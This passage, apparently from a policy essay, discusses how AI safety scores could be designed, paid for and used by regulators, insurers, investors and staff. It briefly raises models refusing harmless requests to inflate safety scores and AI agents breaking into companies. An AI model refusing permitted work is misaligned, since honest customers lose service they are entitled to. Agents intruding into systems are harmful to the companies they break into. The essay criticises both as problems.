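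The score for harm to others should also fall when a model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by blocking more requests of every kind, and honest customers would have good reason to avoid the models that did well. Some details should stay private, because a public list of what each model will help with would be useful to criminals, but raters could share them with insurers and regulators. Raters should also say which underlying model each product uses, so that an insurer can see how many of its customers the same fault would affect.

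Regulators could use the scores to set minimum standards. They could also use them in place of company size in Friedman's formula, so that careful developers would owe less for their rivals' disasters. Courts could use the scores as evidence of what a developer could reasonably have done.

Investors are less likely than regulators to act on harm to strangers. Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of an AI investment,

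*risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)*

where *E(X)* is the average return the investor expects, *σ(X)* measures how much the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Harm to outsiders appears nowhere in it unless it affects the company's returns, so an investor who uses this formula is in the same position as the manager. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies has a better reason to care, because it may also own the companies that an AI developer's agents break into.

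Outside government, staff may be the most promising readers of safety information. A researcher with similar offers from two developers can act on even a slight concern for strangers while giving up little. She also matters more to a developer than one customer among millions. Sam Altman planned to meet OpenAI's employees within days of the Pentagon deal, but outsiders don't know how much their views changed the deal.

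Somebody has to pay for a score that most customers don't want. If developers pay, raters have a reason to please them. Insurers would pay if the law made them cover the harm, but they would probably keep the results to themselves. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI could fund public oversight of the industry, and some of that money could pay for a score that anyone can read.
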